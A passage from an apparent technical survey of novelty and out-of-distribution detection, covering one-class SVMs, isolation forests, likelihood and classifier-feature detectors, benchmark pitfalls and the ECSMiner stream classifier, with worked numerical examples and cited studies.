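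### The one-class support vector machine

A one-class SVM learns a boundary around most of the training data. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, set out to find a simple region that a new normal input would fall outside with at most a chosen probability. The method computes a weighted sum of similarities to the training inputs xᵢ and subtracts a threshold ρ:

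f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − ρ

The input is inside the region if f(x) is positive. The usual similarity function is k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), as in RBF networks. Training chooses the weights αᵢ and the threshold ρ by solving:

minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to w · φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here φ maps each input to a space where the dot product of two mapped inputs equals their similarity k, and w is the weighted sum of the mapped training inputs. ξᵢ measures how far training input i lies outside the boundary, and ν limits the share of training inputs outside the boundary. Only training inputs on or outside the boundary get a weight above zero, so the detector can discard the rest.

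If ν is 1, every training input has the same weight and f depends on the average similarity. With γ = 0.05, the average similarity to the training inputs of class B is 0.155 for a typical normal input, 0.049 for a normal input at the 0.1% alarm threshold, and 0.004 for a typical input shifted to +3. The shifted input is below the threshold, so the one-class SVM detects this shift too.

The result depends heavily on γ. With γ = 1, the average similarity of a normal input falls to about 2 in 100 million. Each training input is then similar only to itself, so the region shrinks to small areas around individual training inputs, and nearly all new normal inputs fall outside it. If γ is very small and the training data contain both classes, the score depends only on the distance from the centre of all the data. The most normal input would then have every feature at 0, halfway between the two classes,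 where almost no training data lie. An engineer without examples of novel inputs can check for false alarms on held-out data, but has little else to guide the choice of γ.

This sensitivity may explain the method's weak results in a large comparison. Gu and colleagues added nearest-neighbour methods to an existing benchmark of more than 20,000 synthetic data sets. They counted a method as failing on a data set if either of two measures of its ranking was not clearly better than chance. The one-class SVM failed on 80% of the data sets, the k-th nearest neighbour on 71% and the isolation forest on 67%. The data used to fit the detectors already contained the anomalies. A novelty detector with clean training data has an easier task, so how the methods compare is more informative than their failure rates.

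### Isolation forests

An isolation forest counts how many random cuts it takes to separate an input from the training data. *Isolation forests* (Cortes, 2021) gives the standard settings of 100 trees, each built from 256 randomly chosen training inputs. To build a tree, the algorithm picks a random feature and a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum, then splits the inputs at that value. It repeats this within each part until every input is alone or the tree is eight cuts deep.

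A new input then passes down each tree. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, give the score as:

s(x) = 2^(−average depth / c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

H(m) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. If an input's branch reached the depth limit, the algorithm adds an estimate of the cuts still needed to isolate the input. With n = 256, c(n) is about 10.2. An average depth of 10.2 gives a score of 0.5, while a depth of 4 gives 0.76, which suggests an anomaly.

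Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the exact average depth for data with one feature and no depth limit. For sorted values x₁ to xₙ, it is:

depth(xᵢ) = Σ_{j=2..i} (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xᵢ − xⱼ₋₁) + Σ_{j=i+1..n} (xⱼ − xⱼ₋₁)/(xⱼ − xᵢ)

For the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the average depth of the outlier 10 is 1.34, while the others lie between 2.5 and 3.4. The formula also shows why isolation forests are better at finding outliers at the edge of the data than in the middle. In the set 0, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, the value 0 is 4 away from its nearest neighbour and has an average depth of 1.75. In the set 0, 1, 2, 6, 10, 11, 12, the value 6 is 4 away from both neighbours, but its average depth is 2.73, almost the same as the 2.74 of the ordinary values 0 and 12. This bias does little harm under an extreme shift, which usually moves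 inputs towards or beyond the edge of every feature.

Beyond the edge, however, the score levels off. In the first set, moving the outlier from 10 to 1,000 lowers its depth only from 1.34 to 1.003. For new inputs beyond the edge, the score stops changing entirely, because all cuts lie within the range of the training data. An input with every feature at 30 follows the same path through every tree as one with every feature at 3,000, so the forest can still flag both but cannot rank them.

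Cortes tested a correction that doesn't count a cut if the input's value lies outside the range at that point in the tree by more than the range's width. It raised the average AUROC over 17 data sets only from 79.08% to 79.12%. But Cortes scored the same data the forests were fitted to, which would contain few values that far out, so the test provides little evidence about extreme shifts.

Because each cut uses a single feature, a forest may also accept an unfamiliar combination of familiar values. Hariri and colleagues trained a forest on two clusters in a plane, around (0, 10) and (10, 0). It gave low anomaly scores to the empty areas around (0, 0) and (10, 10), where each coordinate is common on its own. In the 20-feature example, an input with ten features near −1 and ten near +1 poses the same problem. For such inputs, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearer class averages about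 53, which is above the threshold. Hariri and colleagues addressed the problem by cutting along random slopes that involve several features at once, which raised the AUROC on the two clusters from 86.9% to 99.9%.

A forest is also poor at detecting a fault in just one of many features. With 20 features and at most eight cuts on a path, at least 66% of the paths never use the faulty feature, and averaging over trees dilutes the evidence from the paths that do. *Distribution and volume based scoring for Isolation Forests* (2023) tested this with 127 normal points in a ten-dimensional cube and one point slightly outside it in a single dimension. Averaging the trees gave an AUROC of 78%, while relying on the trees with the most extreme scores gave 98%. The better way to combine the evidence depends on how many features have moved, as it does when choosing between squared distance and the largest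 deviation.

Faulty training inputs affect isolation forests less when they are scattered than when they are clustered. *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) proves that, with large samples, the method detects the support of the training distribution even if the training data contain sparse anomalies. But it misses dense clusters of anomalies because it treats them as part of the support.

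### Many irrelevant features

Adding features helps a detector if the shift changes them and hurts it otherwise. Suppose the classifier in the example receives another 980 independent features that carry no information about the class, and the fault leaves them unchanged. The threshold for D² rises to about 1,144. The shift still adds 80 to D², but the average before the shift is now 1,000, so the detector catches only about 9% of the shifted inputs instead of nearly all of them. The test of the largest deviation does worse, catching about 4%.

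If all 1,000 features move, even a small shift is easy to detect. When each feature is half a standard deviation from B's mean, D² rises by 250 and the detector catches about 98% of the inputs. With a set of 20 features, it would catch the same shift about 1% of the time. The caveat about correlation also applies here, since 1,000 features that all follow one common cause provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent ones.

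This helps reconcile conflicting statements about high-dimensional data. According to *Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (2024), distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows because they concentrate around their mean. *A geometric framework for outlier detection in high-dimensional data* (2022) had already argued that this happens only under fairly specific conditions. It need not happen if the data form well-separated clusters or vary in only a few underlying directions, and it also depends on how much of the data is signal.

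*Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (Cao and Xiang, 2024) lists robustness to irrelevant features as an advantage of isolation methods, but Gu and colleagues' results suggest that this robustness has limits. On two data sets with 617 features, the isolation forest had AUROCs of 55% and 56%, while averaging the distances to the k nearest neighbours gave 68% and 72%. With 4,970 features, the forest performed at chance and the neighbour method reached only 57%. On two data sets with about 30 features, both methods exceeded 92%. Gu and colleagues attribute the forest's weakness to the many features that its random cuts never use.

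An engineer who knows which features matter can remove the others or reduce their weight. *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities* (2026) does this by making cuts on some features more likely than on others. But a feature that doesn't help with classification may be the only one that reveals a fault.

### Shifts that no detector can find

If class A's inputs move to +1 instead of +3, they have the same distribution as class B. The classifier labels them all B, and half of its answers are wrong, as before. No detector that examines single inputs can find the shifted class A inputs, even with a better distance measure or more training data, because any rule that flagged them would flag genuine class B inputs just as often.

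The population does change, as the share of inputs that the classifier labels B rises from 50% to 100%. The monitor of predicted classes described earlier can therefore react quickly. If the share were still 50%, ten B labels in a row would occur only about once in a thousand sets of ten.

Between these extremes, the best detector depends on the shift. Suppose class A moves to +2, so that every feature is 1 above B's mean. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the squared distance detects 29% of the inputs. A test on the average of the 20 features detects 88%, because it adds up deviations in the same direction before squaring. Even a test designed for this exact shift could detect only 92%. But if ten features are 1 above B's mean and ten are 1 below, the squared distance still detects 29%, while the test on the average detects no more than its false-alarm rate of 0.1% because the deviations cancel.

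This trade-off is unavoidable. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% has to accept a region that contains 99.9% of normal inputs, and it will miss any novel inputs inside that region. Making the region smaller causes more false alarms, and changing its shape changes which shifts the detector misses. Zheng and colleagues go further and call unsupervised anomaly detection inherently subjective, because without labels people can reasonably disagree about which inputs are anomalies.

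In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang and Li (2024) studied the limits of novelty detection using a standard theory of learning, in which a task is learnable if enough training data bring the error close to the best possible. They proved that novelty detection is not learnable in several general settings. They also found conditions under which it is learnable, and argued that some practical problems meet those conditions.

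*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) distinguishes uniform learnability, where one amount of training data must be enough for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount can depend on the case. Uniform learnability may be impossible, but non-uniform learnability is often achievable. For example, if novel inputs stay at least a distance r from the normal region, a nearest-neighbour detector can find them once the training data fill that region with gaps smaller than r. Some amount of data is enough for any fixed r, but a smaller r requires more, so no single amount is enough for every r. Detecting an extreme shift, where r is large, therefore takes far less data than detecting a subtle one, provided the inputs don't land on another class.

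## Detectors that use a neural network's densities or internal features

Distances between raw inputs work better for tables of sensor readings than for images. If a camera moves slightly, thousands of pixel values can change even though the photograph still shows the same object. Detectors for images and text therefore usually rely on a neural network. Some use a generative model to estimate how probable each input is. Others compute a score from a trained classifier's outputs or hidden-layer features.

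### Higher likelihoods for unrelated images

A normalising flow is a network that converts each input reversibly into a point of a simple distribution, which lets it calculate the input's probability density p(x), also called its likelihood. Training raises the likelihood of the training data, so an unfamiliar input should have a low likelihood.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that generative models can give higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to new images of the kind they were trained on. Models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs did this with pictures of house numbers, and models trained on pictures of clothing did it with handwritten digits.

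Part of the explanation is that density differs from probability. The probability of a region is its density times its volume, so a region with a very high density can contain almost no data if its volume is small enough. Suppose a model treats the 3,072 values of a small colour image as independent Gaussian variables, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The log density is a constant minus half the sum of the squared values. This sum averages 3,072 for normal images and is 0 for a plain image with every value at the mean. The plain image therefore has the highest density, although the model would almost never generate it.

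Low-contrast images get higher densities in the same way. If their values have a standard deviation of 0.5, the sum averages 768 and the log density is 1,152 higher than for a normal image. Across normal images, the log density has a standard deviation of only 39. Nalisnick and colleagues noted this effect in the house numbers, whose pixel values have a similar mean to those of the photographs but vary less.

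Smooth areas add to the problem because a model can predict each pixel from its neighbours. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which the background dominated an image's low-level statistics and raised the likelihood of novel images. A blank picture from a broken camera is an extreme case.

Tables of readings can have the same problem. In the earlier example with 20 features, the log density of class B falls as the squared Mahalanobis distance D² rises, so a low density reveals the shift to +3. But if a faulty data link replaced every reading with its class B average, D² would be 0 and the density would be at its maximum. Normal inputs almost never have a D² below 5.4, so an alarm that triggers when D² is below 5.4 or above 47.5 would catch both the shift and the faulty link while keeping the false-alarm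 rate at 0.1%.

### Three corrections

The two-sided alarm is a simple typicality test. It flags inputs whose likelihood is unusually high or low:

|log p(x) − average log p of normal inputs| > ε

Nalisnick and colleagues later proposed a test of this kind for batches of inputs. It would detect the plain and low-contrast images in the example. It would miss an image with one half blank and the other at twice the normal variance, because the squared values would still add up to about 3,072.

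A likelihood ratio compares an input's likelihood under two models. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) trains the second model on randomly altered inputs, so that it learns the background statistics but less of the meaningful content. The score is log p(x) − log p_background(x), so a smooth background, which raises both terms, largely cancels out. The result depends on how strongly the training inputs were altered, and that strength is hard to choose without examples of novel inputs.

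In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues replaced the second model with an ordinary image compressor such as PNG. They converted the likelihood into the number of bits the model would need to encode the image, then subtracted the size of the compressed file. Suppose a familiar photograph needs 10,000 bits with the model and 18,000 with the compressor, while a house number needs 7,000 and 12,000. The differences are −8,000 and −5,000, so the house number now counts as stranger despite its higher likelihood.

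These corrections work on the cases that motivated them, but each adds an assumption about what novel inputs look like. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that some such assumption is unavoidable. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is novel are proportional to p(x | novel) / p(x), and a model of normal data estimates only the denominator. If novel inputs were spread evenly over the input space, the numerator would be constant and low p(x) would be the ideal criterion. But whether inputs are spread evenly depends on the scale used to measure them, because inputs spread evenly over pressure are not spread evenly over its logarithm.

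Li and colleagues illustrate the conflict with normal data drawn from a bell curve around 0 and novel data from one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The correct model of the normal data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model centred infinitely far to the left ranks them by value and reaches 92.1%, although it describes the normal data as badly as possible. This works only because the novel data are known to lie on the right. If they lay around −2, the second model would score 7.9%, while the correct one would still score 85.5%.

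Their experiments with real images support the same conclusion. They modelled an image classifier's features with one Gaussian distribution per class, then gradually replaced the estimated covariance with the identity matrix. This worsened the fit to the normal data but improved detection. Among normalising flows of different sizes trained on photographs of faces, those with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. The training loss of a diffusion transformer, a newer type of image generator, also failed to separate novel images from familiar ones.

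Li and colleagues argue that the typicality test does not resolve the dispute, because different definitions of typicality can give very different results and the choice between them can be arbitrary. An engineer can still use a density model to detect a known type of fault, but a higher likelihood on normal data is not evidence of better detection.

### Scores added to a trained classifier

Detectors that work with an existing classifier need no second large model. The simplest uses the highest softmax probability and treats low confidence as a sign of novelty. The energy score uses the class scores v₁, v₂ and so on before softmax:

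E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(vₖ)

Adding or subtracting the same amount from every class score changes the negative energy but not the highest softmax probability. For example, raising scores of 4, 1 and 0 to 14, 11 and 10 leaves the highest probability at 93.6% but increases the negative energy from 4.07 to 14.07. A familiar input should have a high negative energy.

The Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors described earlier can also use the features in the classifier's last hidden layer instead of the raw inputs. Some versions first normalise each feature vector, dividing it by its length so that only its direction counts. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein found that these lengths vary greatly, which violates the Gaussian assumption behind the Mahalanobis distance and makes its performance differ between models. Normalising the features largely fixed this.

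A small example shows what each method can miss. A network has two features in its last hidden layer and uses them directly as the scores for two classes. The features average (5, 1) for class A and (1, 5) for class B, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table compares a typical class A input with three novel ones, using thresholds that give a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%.

| Input | Features | Highest softmax probability | Negative energy | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Distance after normalising |
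|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical class A | (5, 1) | 98.2% | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Magnified tenfold | (50, 10) | over 99.99%, missed | 50.0, missed | 8,424, caught | 0, missed |
| Very faint | (0.5, 0.1) | 59.9%, caught | 1.0, caught | 84, caught | 0, missed |
| Both patterns at once | (5, 5) | 50.0%, caught | 5.7, missed | 64, caught | 0.58, caught |

Normalising removes differences in feature length that disturb the Mahalanobis distance, but it also removes the evidence that an input is far too strong or too weak. In a real network, magnifying an input usually changes the direction of its features too, so a detector with normalised features may still be able to detect such an input. The nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues also normalises the features. None of the methods in the table could detect a novel input whose features are (5, 1).

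Energy does not reliably solve the overconfidence of ReLU networks on distant inputs. If at least one class score keeps rising with distance, the negative energy rises too, and the input looks more and more familiar. If all the scores fall, energy can identify novel inputs that softmax confidence misses. For example, scores of −100, −110 and −120 give a softmax confidence above 99.99% but a negative energy of about −100, which is far too low for a familiar input.

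Gram-matrix detectors use features from early layers of the network as well as late ones. In each layer, they multiply the activations of each pair of features and add up the products over all positions in the image. For each predicted class, they record the lowest and highest value of every sum in the training data. A new input's score depends on how far its sums fall outside the ranges for its predicted class.

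In the example, the square of the first feature would normally lie between about 12 and 43 for class A, but it is 2,500 for the magnified input and 0.25 for the faint one. The product of the two features would rarely exceed 14, but it is 25 for the input with both patterns. The detector therefore catches all three inputs. It can still miss a novel input whose values all stay within the recorded ranges, and a few faulty training images can widen those ranges considerably.

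The best detector can change from one test set to the next. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares detectors on a network trained on CIFAR images. On cropped photographs of scenes, the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95% was 93.0% for Mahalanobis distance and 5.3% for energy. On images of textures, both rates were about 39%, but Mahalanobis distance had the higher AUROC, at 94.2% against 88.9% for energy.

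### Twenty-one detectors on 56 versions of one network

How the classifier was trained also matters. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier. All 56 were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, but with different training recipes. Some recipes distorted or mixed the images, some added small adversarial changes, and some began with training without labels.

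The eight test sets cover four grades of novelty:

| Grade | Test sets | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Near | SSB-Hard, NINCO | Objects similar to ImageNet classes |
| Far | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | Plants and animals, surfaces, varied photographs |
| Extreme | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Small grey images of digits and clothing |
| Synthetic | NINCO unit tests | Artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures |

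Near inputs were the hardest, and few detectors easily reached a high AUROC on them. But results varied more between versions of the network on extreme and synthetic inputs, which should have been easy, than on near inputs. A detector that looks stable on near inputs can therefore become unreliable on much stranger ones when the training recipe changes.

Krumpl and colleagues suggest that the last layers discard information about structurally simple images. A network can distinguish dog breeds without representing a grey digit in detail, so the digit may leave few traces in the features that most detectors use. Earlier layers still represent edges and textures. This would explain why the Gram-matrix detector, which uses those layers, was notably robust on extreme and synthetic inputs.

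They also divided the variance in AUROC among its possible sources. The grade of novelty accounted for 34.2% and the pairing of detector and training recipe for 21.1%. The recipe alone accounted for 9.7% and the detector alone for 7.1%, so knowing which detector is best on average is of limited use for a particular network. They then repeated the analysis with one grade left out each time:

| Grade left out | Variance due to grade of novelty | Variance due to pairing |
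|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2% | 21.1% |
| Near | 6.8% | 33.9% |
| Far | 42.2% | 16.5% |
| Extreme | 40.2% | 19.8% |
| Synthetic | 31.5% | 22.5% |

Far, extreme and synthetic inputs were about equally difficult on average, so the grade of shift hardly matters once near inputs are excluded. The pairing of detector and network then accounts for a third of the variance. Anyone concerned mainly with extreme shifts should therefore test the detector on the exact network that will be deployed, and repeat the test after retraining.

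Higher accuracy did not guarantee better detection. The most accurate network classified 80.9% of normal images correctly but had an average AUROC of only 74.3%. A network trained with AugMix, a method that blends several distorted copies of an image, had an accuracy of 77.6% and an average AUROC of 89.7%. The most accurate network's training recipe compressed its features and made many of them almost zero. This especially harms ReAct, a detector that caps unusually strong activations. At a true-positive rate of 95%, ReAct's false-positive rate was 16.8% with the standard network and 88.6% with the most accurate one.

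Detectors based only on the classifier's outputs also confused novel images with difficult normal ones. The highest softmax probability distinguished novel images from correctly classified normal images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of only 67.7%. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 89.1% and 84.0%, and the Gram-matrix detector scored 89.7% in both comparisons.

The test results probably overstate how well some detectors perform, because Krumpl and colleagues tuned their settings on a validation set that included novel images. An engineer without such images would have to guess the settings. The extreme test sets contain valid images with an unusual structure rather than readings outside their normal range, so they provide little evidence about a classifier for reactor signals, where magnification is the more likely problem.

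### What the test sets contain

Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) introduced the synthetic images with the NINCO test set in *In or Out?* They called them unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on individual parts of a program. The images include noise and plain colours, which people easily recognise as strange. Some detectors that perform well on photographs of novel objects still classify these images as familiar.

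A plain image gives the network no edges or textures to respond to, so the image's features depend mostly on the network's built-in constants. Plain images of similar colour therefore have nearly the same features. The detector misses almost all of these images if their features resemble those of a familiar class, and catches almost all of them otherwise. This could explain part of the large spread that Krumpl and colleagues found. Unit tests are useful before deployment because they need no collection of novel objects and each failure points to a specific weakness.

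Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO partly to replace faulty test sets. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports their finding that in some widely used test sets, more than half of the supposedly novel images contained objects from ImageNet classes. A detector that correctly accepted such an image would have lost points.

Balachandran found a different fault in a benchmark of scanned documents. The detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance. Memos, the supposedly novel class, were one of the classifier's training classes and were also in the data used to define what was normal. The detector therefore ranked them as more familiar than the held-out normal documents. After Balachandran removed the memos from training and retrained the classifier, the same detector scored 91.1%.

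Other benchmarks may have the same fault if a classifier trained with labels separates the classes perfectly while every detector without labels does poorly, as happened with the leaked memos. Balachandran looked for this pattern in 24 standard pairs of familiar and novel image sets and found it in only one, CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10, which is known to be hard because the two contain such similar photographs. The standard pairs therefore probably do not have this fault, although a very hard pair can show the same pattern without being faulty.

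### Red ink and black ink

Inputs that differ more from the training data are not always easier to detect, although grades of novelty are based on the assumption that they are. Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without ink marks, then tested detectors on photographs with ink marks. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink, even though red is closer to the colour of the lesions.

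They call this the invisible gorilla effect, after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white overlooked a person in a black gorilla suit. They tested 40 detectors with 3,795 settings on skin photographs, chest X-rays and pictures of industrial parts. Most detectors became significantly worse when the unfamiliar object differed in colour or brightness from the part of the image that the classifier needed.

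The difference might have come from the type of photograph, for example if doctors used red ink on clearer pictures. To test this, Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the colour charts in some photographs. They changed red, orange and yellow charts to black, and others to the average colour of a lesion. In the X-ray experiments, they varied the relevant part of the image instead of the unfamiliar object, by darkening the heart in the training images and retraining the classifier.

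Their explanation is that normal images already vary in colour and brightness, so a very different colour adds little to the Mahalanobis distance, as with the correlated features in the earlier example. Detectors that use hidden features were affected more than those based on confidence, which fits this explanation. Removing the colour-sensitive directions from the features reduced the effect for several detectors, but Anthony and colleagues identified those directions using images of the unfamiliar objects, and such images are rarely available in advance.

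The effect applies to small changes. Colour charts that covered more than a tenth of the photograph were easy to detect in every colour, so Anthony and colleagues left them out of the analysis. A shift that alters the whole image should usually be detectable too, unless it mainly follows directions in which normal images already vary.

### Whether these detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection. A detector based on hidden features checks whether those features are unusual, and one based on confidence checks whether the classifier's confidence in the label is low. Neither checks whether the input came from a different distribution. Either check can still give the right answer to that question, but nothing in the classifier's training ensures that it will.

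For example, one network was trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then shown dogs. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the network's features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance.

Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on examples of both familiar and novel features to measure how much information was missing. Ordinary detectors have no access to novel examples, so they treat the error that remains even with this advantage as irreducible. They also found that irrelevant features made ordinary detectors perform much worse. When the Mahalanobis detector used only the most informative directions, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one set of novel images were poor for others, so an engineer could not have chosen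 them in advance.

Low confidence can also reflect ambiguity rather than novelty. A photograph that shows objects from several ImageNet classes is familiar, but its correct label is ambiguous. Detectors based on uncertainty distinguished such photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. Classifiers also often assigned high confidence to novel images. Across 14 networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of the familiar images accepted more than 60% of the novel ones on average.

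Several common remedies have limits of their own:

- Li and colleagues taught a network with the classes keyboard and porcupine an extra class for unfamiliar inputs, using cups and skyscrapers as examples. It then recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice.
- Outlier exposure, the training on unrelated images described earlier, improved the detection of most novel classes. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered images.
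- Uncertainty about the network's weights shrinks as the training data grow, even though novel inputs remain novel. In an experiment with three classes, more training data made detection worse.

The argument about weights depends on the type of model. Li and colleagues tested a linear last layer on fixed features, and enough familiar data determine such a layer's predictions for every input. But the predictions of a Gaussian process with a suitable similarity function stay uncertain far from the data, no matter how many familiar examples it has. So if a model is flexible enough outside the training support, more data does not necessarily remove its uncertainty there.

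The "irreducible" error is also an estimate of the missing information, not a strict limit on every detector. A linear classifier can separate two groups only if they lie on different sides of a flat surface. If novel inputs surrounded the familiar ones on all sides, a linear classifier would do no better than chance, while a detector that measured distance from the centre could detect them all.

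Balachandran responds directly to Li and colleagues and regards the two results as complementary. The leaked memos were a fault in the benchmark that a better procedure removed, whereas Li and colleagues describe a limit that remains on clean data. Balachandran also found evidence for that limit. In 19 clean settings, a classifier trained with labels could use the network's responses to small disturbances to detect the novel class with an AUROC of 87% to 100%. No detector without labels came close to that in general. The responses contained the information needed to detect the novel class, but the familiar data did not show where in the responses to find it.

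Sometimes the information a detector needs seems to be missing. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for networks that predict the properties of materials, covers 264 combinations of data and model. Every detector that used no labels had a median AUROC within one percentage point of chance. Classifiers trained on examples of the novel materials averaged only 54%. Good results on photographs are therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on scientific data.

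The dispute is partly about what a detector is for. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a language model trained to compare pairs of sentences accepts more than 95% of the pairs from another collection, SNLI. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so many of the model's answers may well be correct. An operator deciding whether to trust an answer cares less about where the input came from than about whether the model has learned what it needs. A warning can also be justified for an input from the usual population, as with the 104-year-old patient.

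*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added noise, blur and weather effects to both familiar and novel images. The AUROC of detectors that relied on statistics of the clean training data fell to about 50%. In fog, a car and an unfamiliar vehicle can both be far from every clear training photograph, so distance no longer separates them. A detector that flags both is correct if the aim is to detect fog, but flagging the car is a false alarm if the aim is to find new kinds of vehicle.

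Lee and colleagues avoid the fixed reference by keeping one running average of the features of apparently familiar inputs and another for apparently novel ones. Each new input's score depends on which average it is closer to. On severely altered ImageNet and texture images, the method raised the AUROC by 15.3 percentage points over established methods. In the main tests, however, half of every batch was novel. The method needs a group of novel inputs to form a useful average, so it is less suited to detecting the first novel input in a long normal period.

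The objection is strongest for novel classes that closely resemble familiar ones. The dogs overlapped with the cats because the network lacked the features to separate them. An extreme shift in raw sensor readings can be detected by computing a distance on the readings themselves, which does not depend on what the classifier has learned. The shift may still not show up in a network's features, so a detector should not rely on them alone.

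### Models trained on web-scale data

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to define for a model trained on a large part of the web. Grey images of handwritten digits are an extreme test for a network trained only on ImageNet. A web-scale model has probably been trained on many such images, so the same test would not measure how it handles unfamiliar ones. Anthony and colleagues left out CLIP, which was trained on captioned images from the web, and similar models because these models' training data probably included the public test images or pictures much like them.

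Broader training helps, but progress on difficult cases is slow. The largest model Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2, which learns from unlabeled images. When the novel classes were similar to those in ImageNet, the linear classifier trained on both familiar and novel images still had an error above 5% using this model's features. Detectors without examples of the novel classes did worse because they could not identify the relevant features.

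With CLIP-type models, an input usually counts as novel if it belongs to none of a chosen set of classes. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a detector compares an image with written class names. The model converts the image and each name into a list of numbers and measures their cosine similarity. Softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities. If the only class names are "cat" and "dog", a photograph of an aeroplane should match neither well, even though the model has learned about aeroplanes.

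The limited range of the similarities prevents the unlimited growth in confidence that affects ReLU networks. With three class names and no further scaling, no class can have a probability above 78.7%. But a similarity for the whole image can miss small differences. Liu and colleagues give the example of a bucket that resembles a basket except for the texture of its body. They instead compare individual parts and their arrangement, which reduced the false-positive rate by about 55% on a test with similar bird species.

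Novelty detection for language models requires a similar choice of reference data. *AP-OOD* (2026) detects texts that are unsuitable for a model trained to write summaries. Its AUROC averaged 96.4% without examples of unsuitable texts. Another version uses C4, a large collection of web pages, as a substitute for novel data. Web pages can differ from the documents the model was later trained to summarise, even if it first learned language from the web.

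For a system that answers questions from a set of documents, those documents are a more useful reference for judging novelty than the model's training data. A question about chess may be familiar to the language model, but the system should decline it if its documents cover only medicine. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) tests whether a question falls within the subject of such a collection. Across 16 subjects, a simple region around the known examples averaged 90.9% accuracy with seven dimensions. Logistic regression reached 95.1%, but it used 140 dimensions and needed examples of unsuitable questions.

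## Telling a new group from gradual drift in a data stream

*MINAS* (de Faria, Carvalho and Gama, 2015) gives three explanations for an input in a data stream that a model cannot place: it is noise, it belongs to a known class that is changing, or it is the first example of something new. An operator can ignore noise, but a drifting class requires an updated model, and a new class requires a name from an expert. A single input rarely shows which explanation is right, so most novelty detectors for streams put unfamiliar inputs in a buffer and wait for similar ones.

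*A Systematic Literature Review on Multi-label Data Stream Classification* (2025) calls the arrival of new classes concept evolution, and counts a class as new if none of the model's classifiers was trained on it. Applying that definition requires labels, which a detector usually doesn't have when it must decide. If a known class suddenly moves to an empty region, its inputs look the same as those of a new class appearing there. Without labels, a detector can only separate gradual changes from abrupt ones, and has to assume that abrupt ones are new classes.

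### How ECSMiner decides

*Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints* (Masud, Gao and colleagues, 2009 draft; published in a journal in 2011) describes ECSMiner, a stream classifier with a built-in novelty detector. ECSMiner divides the stream into chunks of 2,000 inputs and trains one classifier on each chunk after its labels arrive. It keeps the six classifiers that are most accurate on the latest labelled chunk.

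ECSMiner groups each chunk into about 50 clusters. For each cluster it stores the centre, the number of members, their mean distance from the centre and the radius, which is the distance to the farthest member. It then deletes the raw data. It also deletes any cluster with fewer than three members, which it treats as noise.

If a new input falls inside a cluster of at least one of the six classifiers, the classifiers vote on its class immediately. If it falls outside all the clusters of all six, it goes into the buffer. This condition is strict in order to filter out drift. Masud, Gao and colleagues (2009) introduced ECSMiner's predecessor in *Integrating Novel Class Detection with Classification for Concept-Drifting Data Streams*. They explain that noise, drift or too little training data can put an input from a known class outside one classifier's clusters, but that it is less likely to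 fall outside all of them. For example, an ordinary input is farther from the centre than all 40 members of its cluster about once in 41 times, but farther than all the members of six matching clusters about once in 241.

The filter works only for slow drift. With a labelling delay of 1,000 inputs, the newest classifier's training data end between 1,000 and 3,000 inputs before the present. Inputs from a known class mostly stay inside its clusters unless the class moves by more than the clusters' radius in that time, in which case they end up in the buffer.

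ECSMiner then checks whether the buffered inputs form a group of their own. Its score, the q-neighbourhood silhouette coefficient (q-NSC), compares two average distances:

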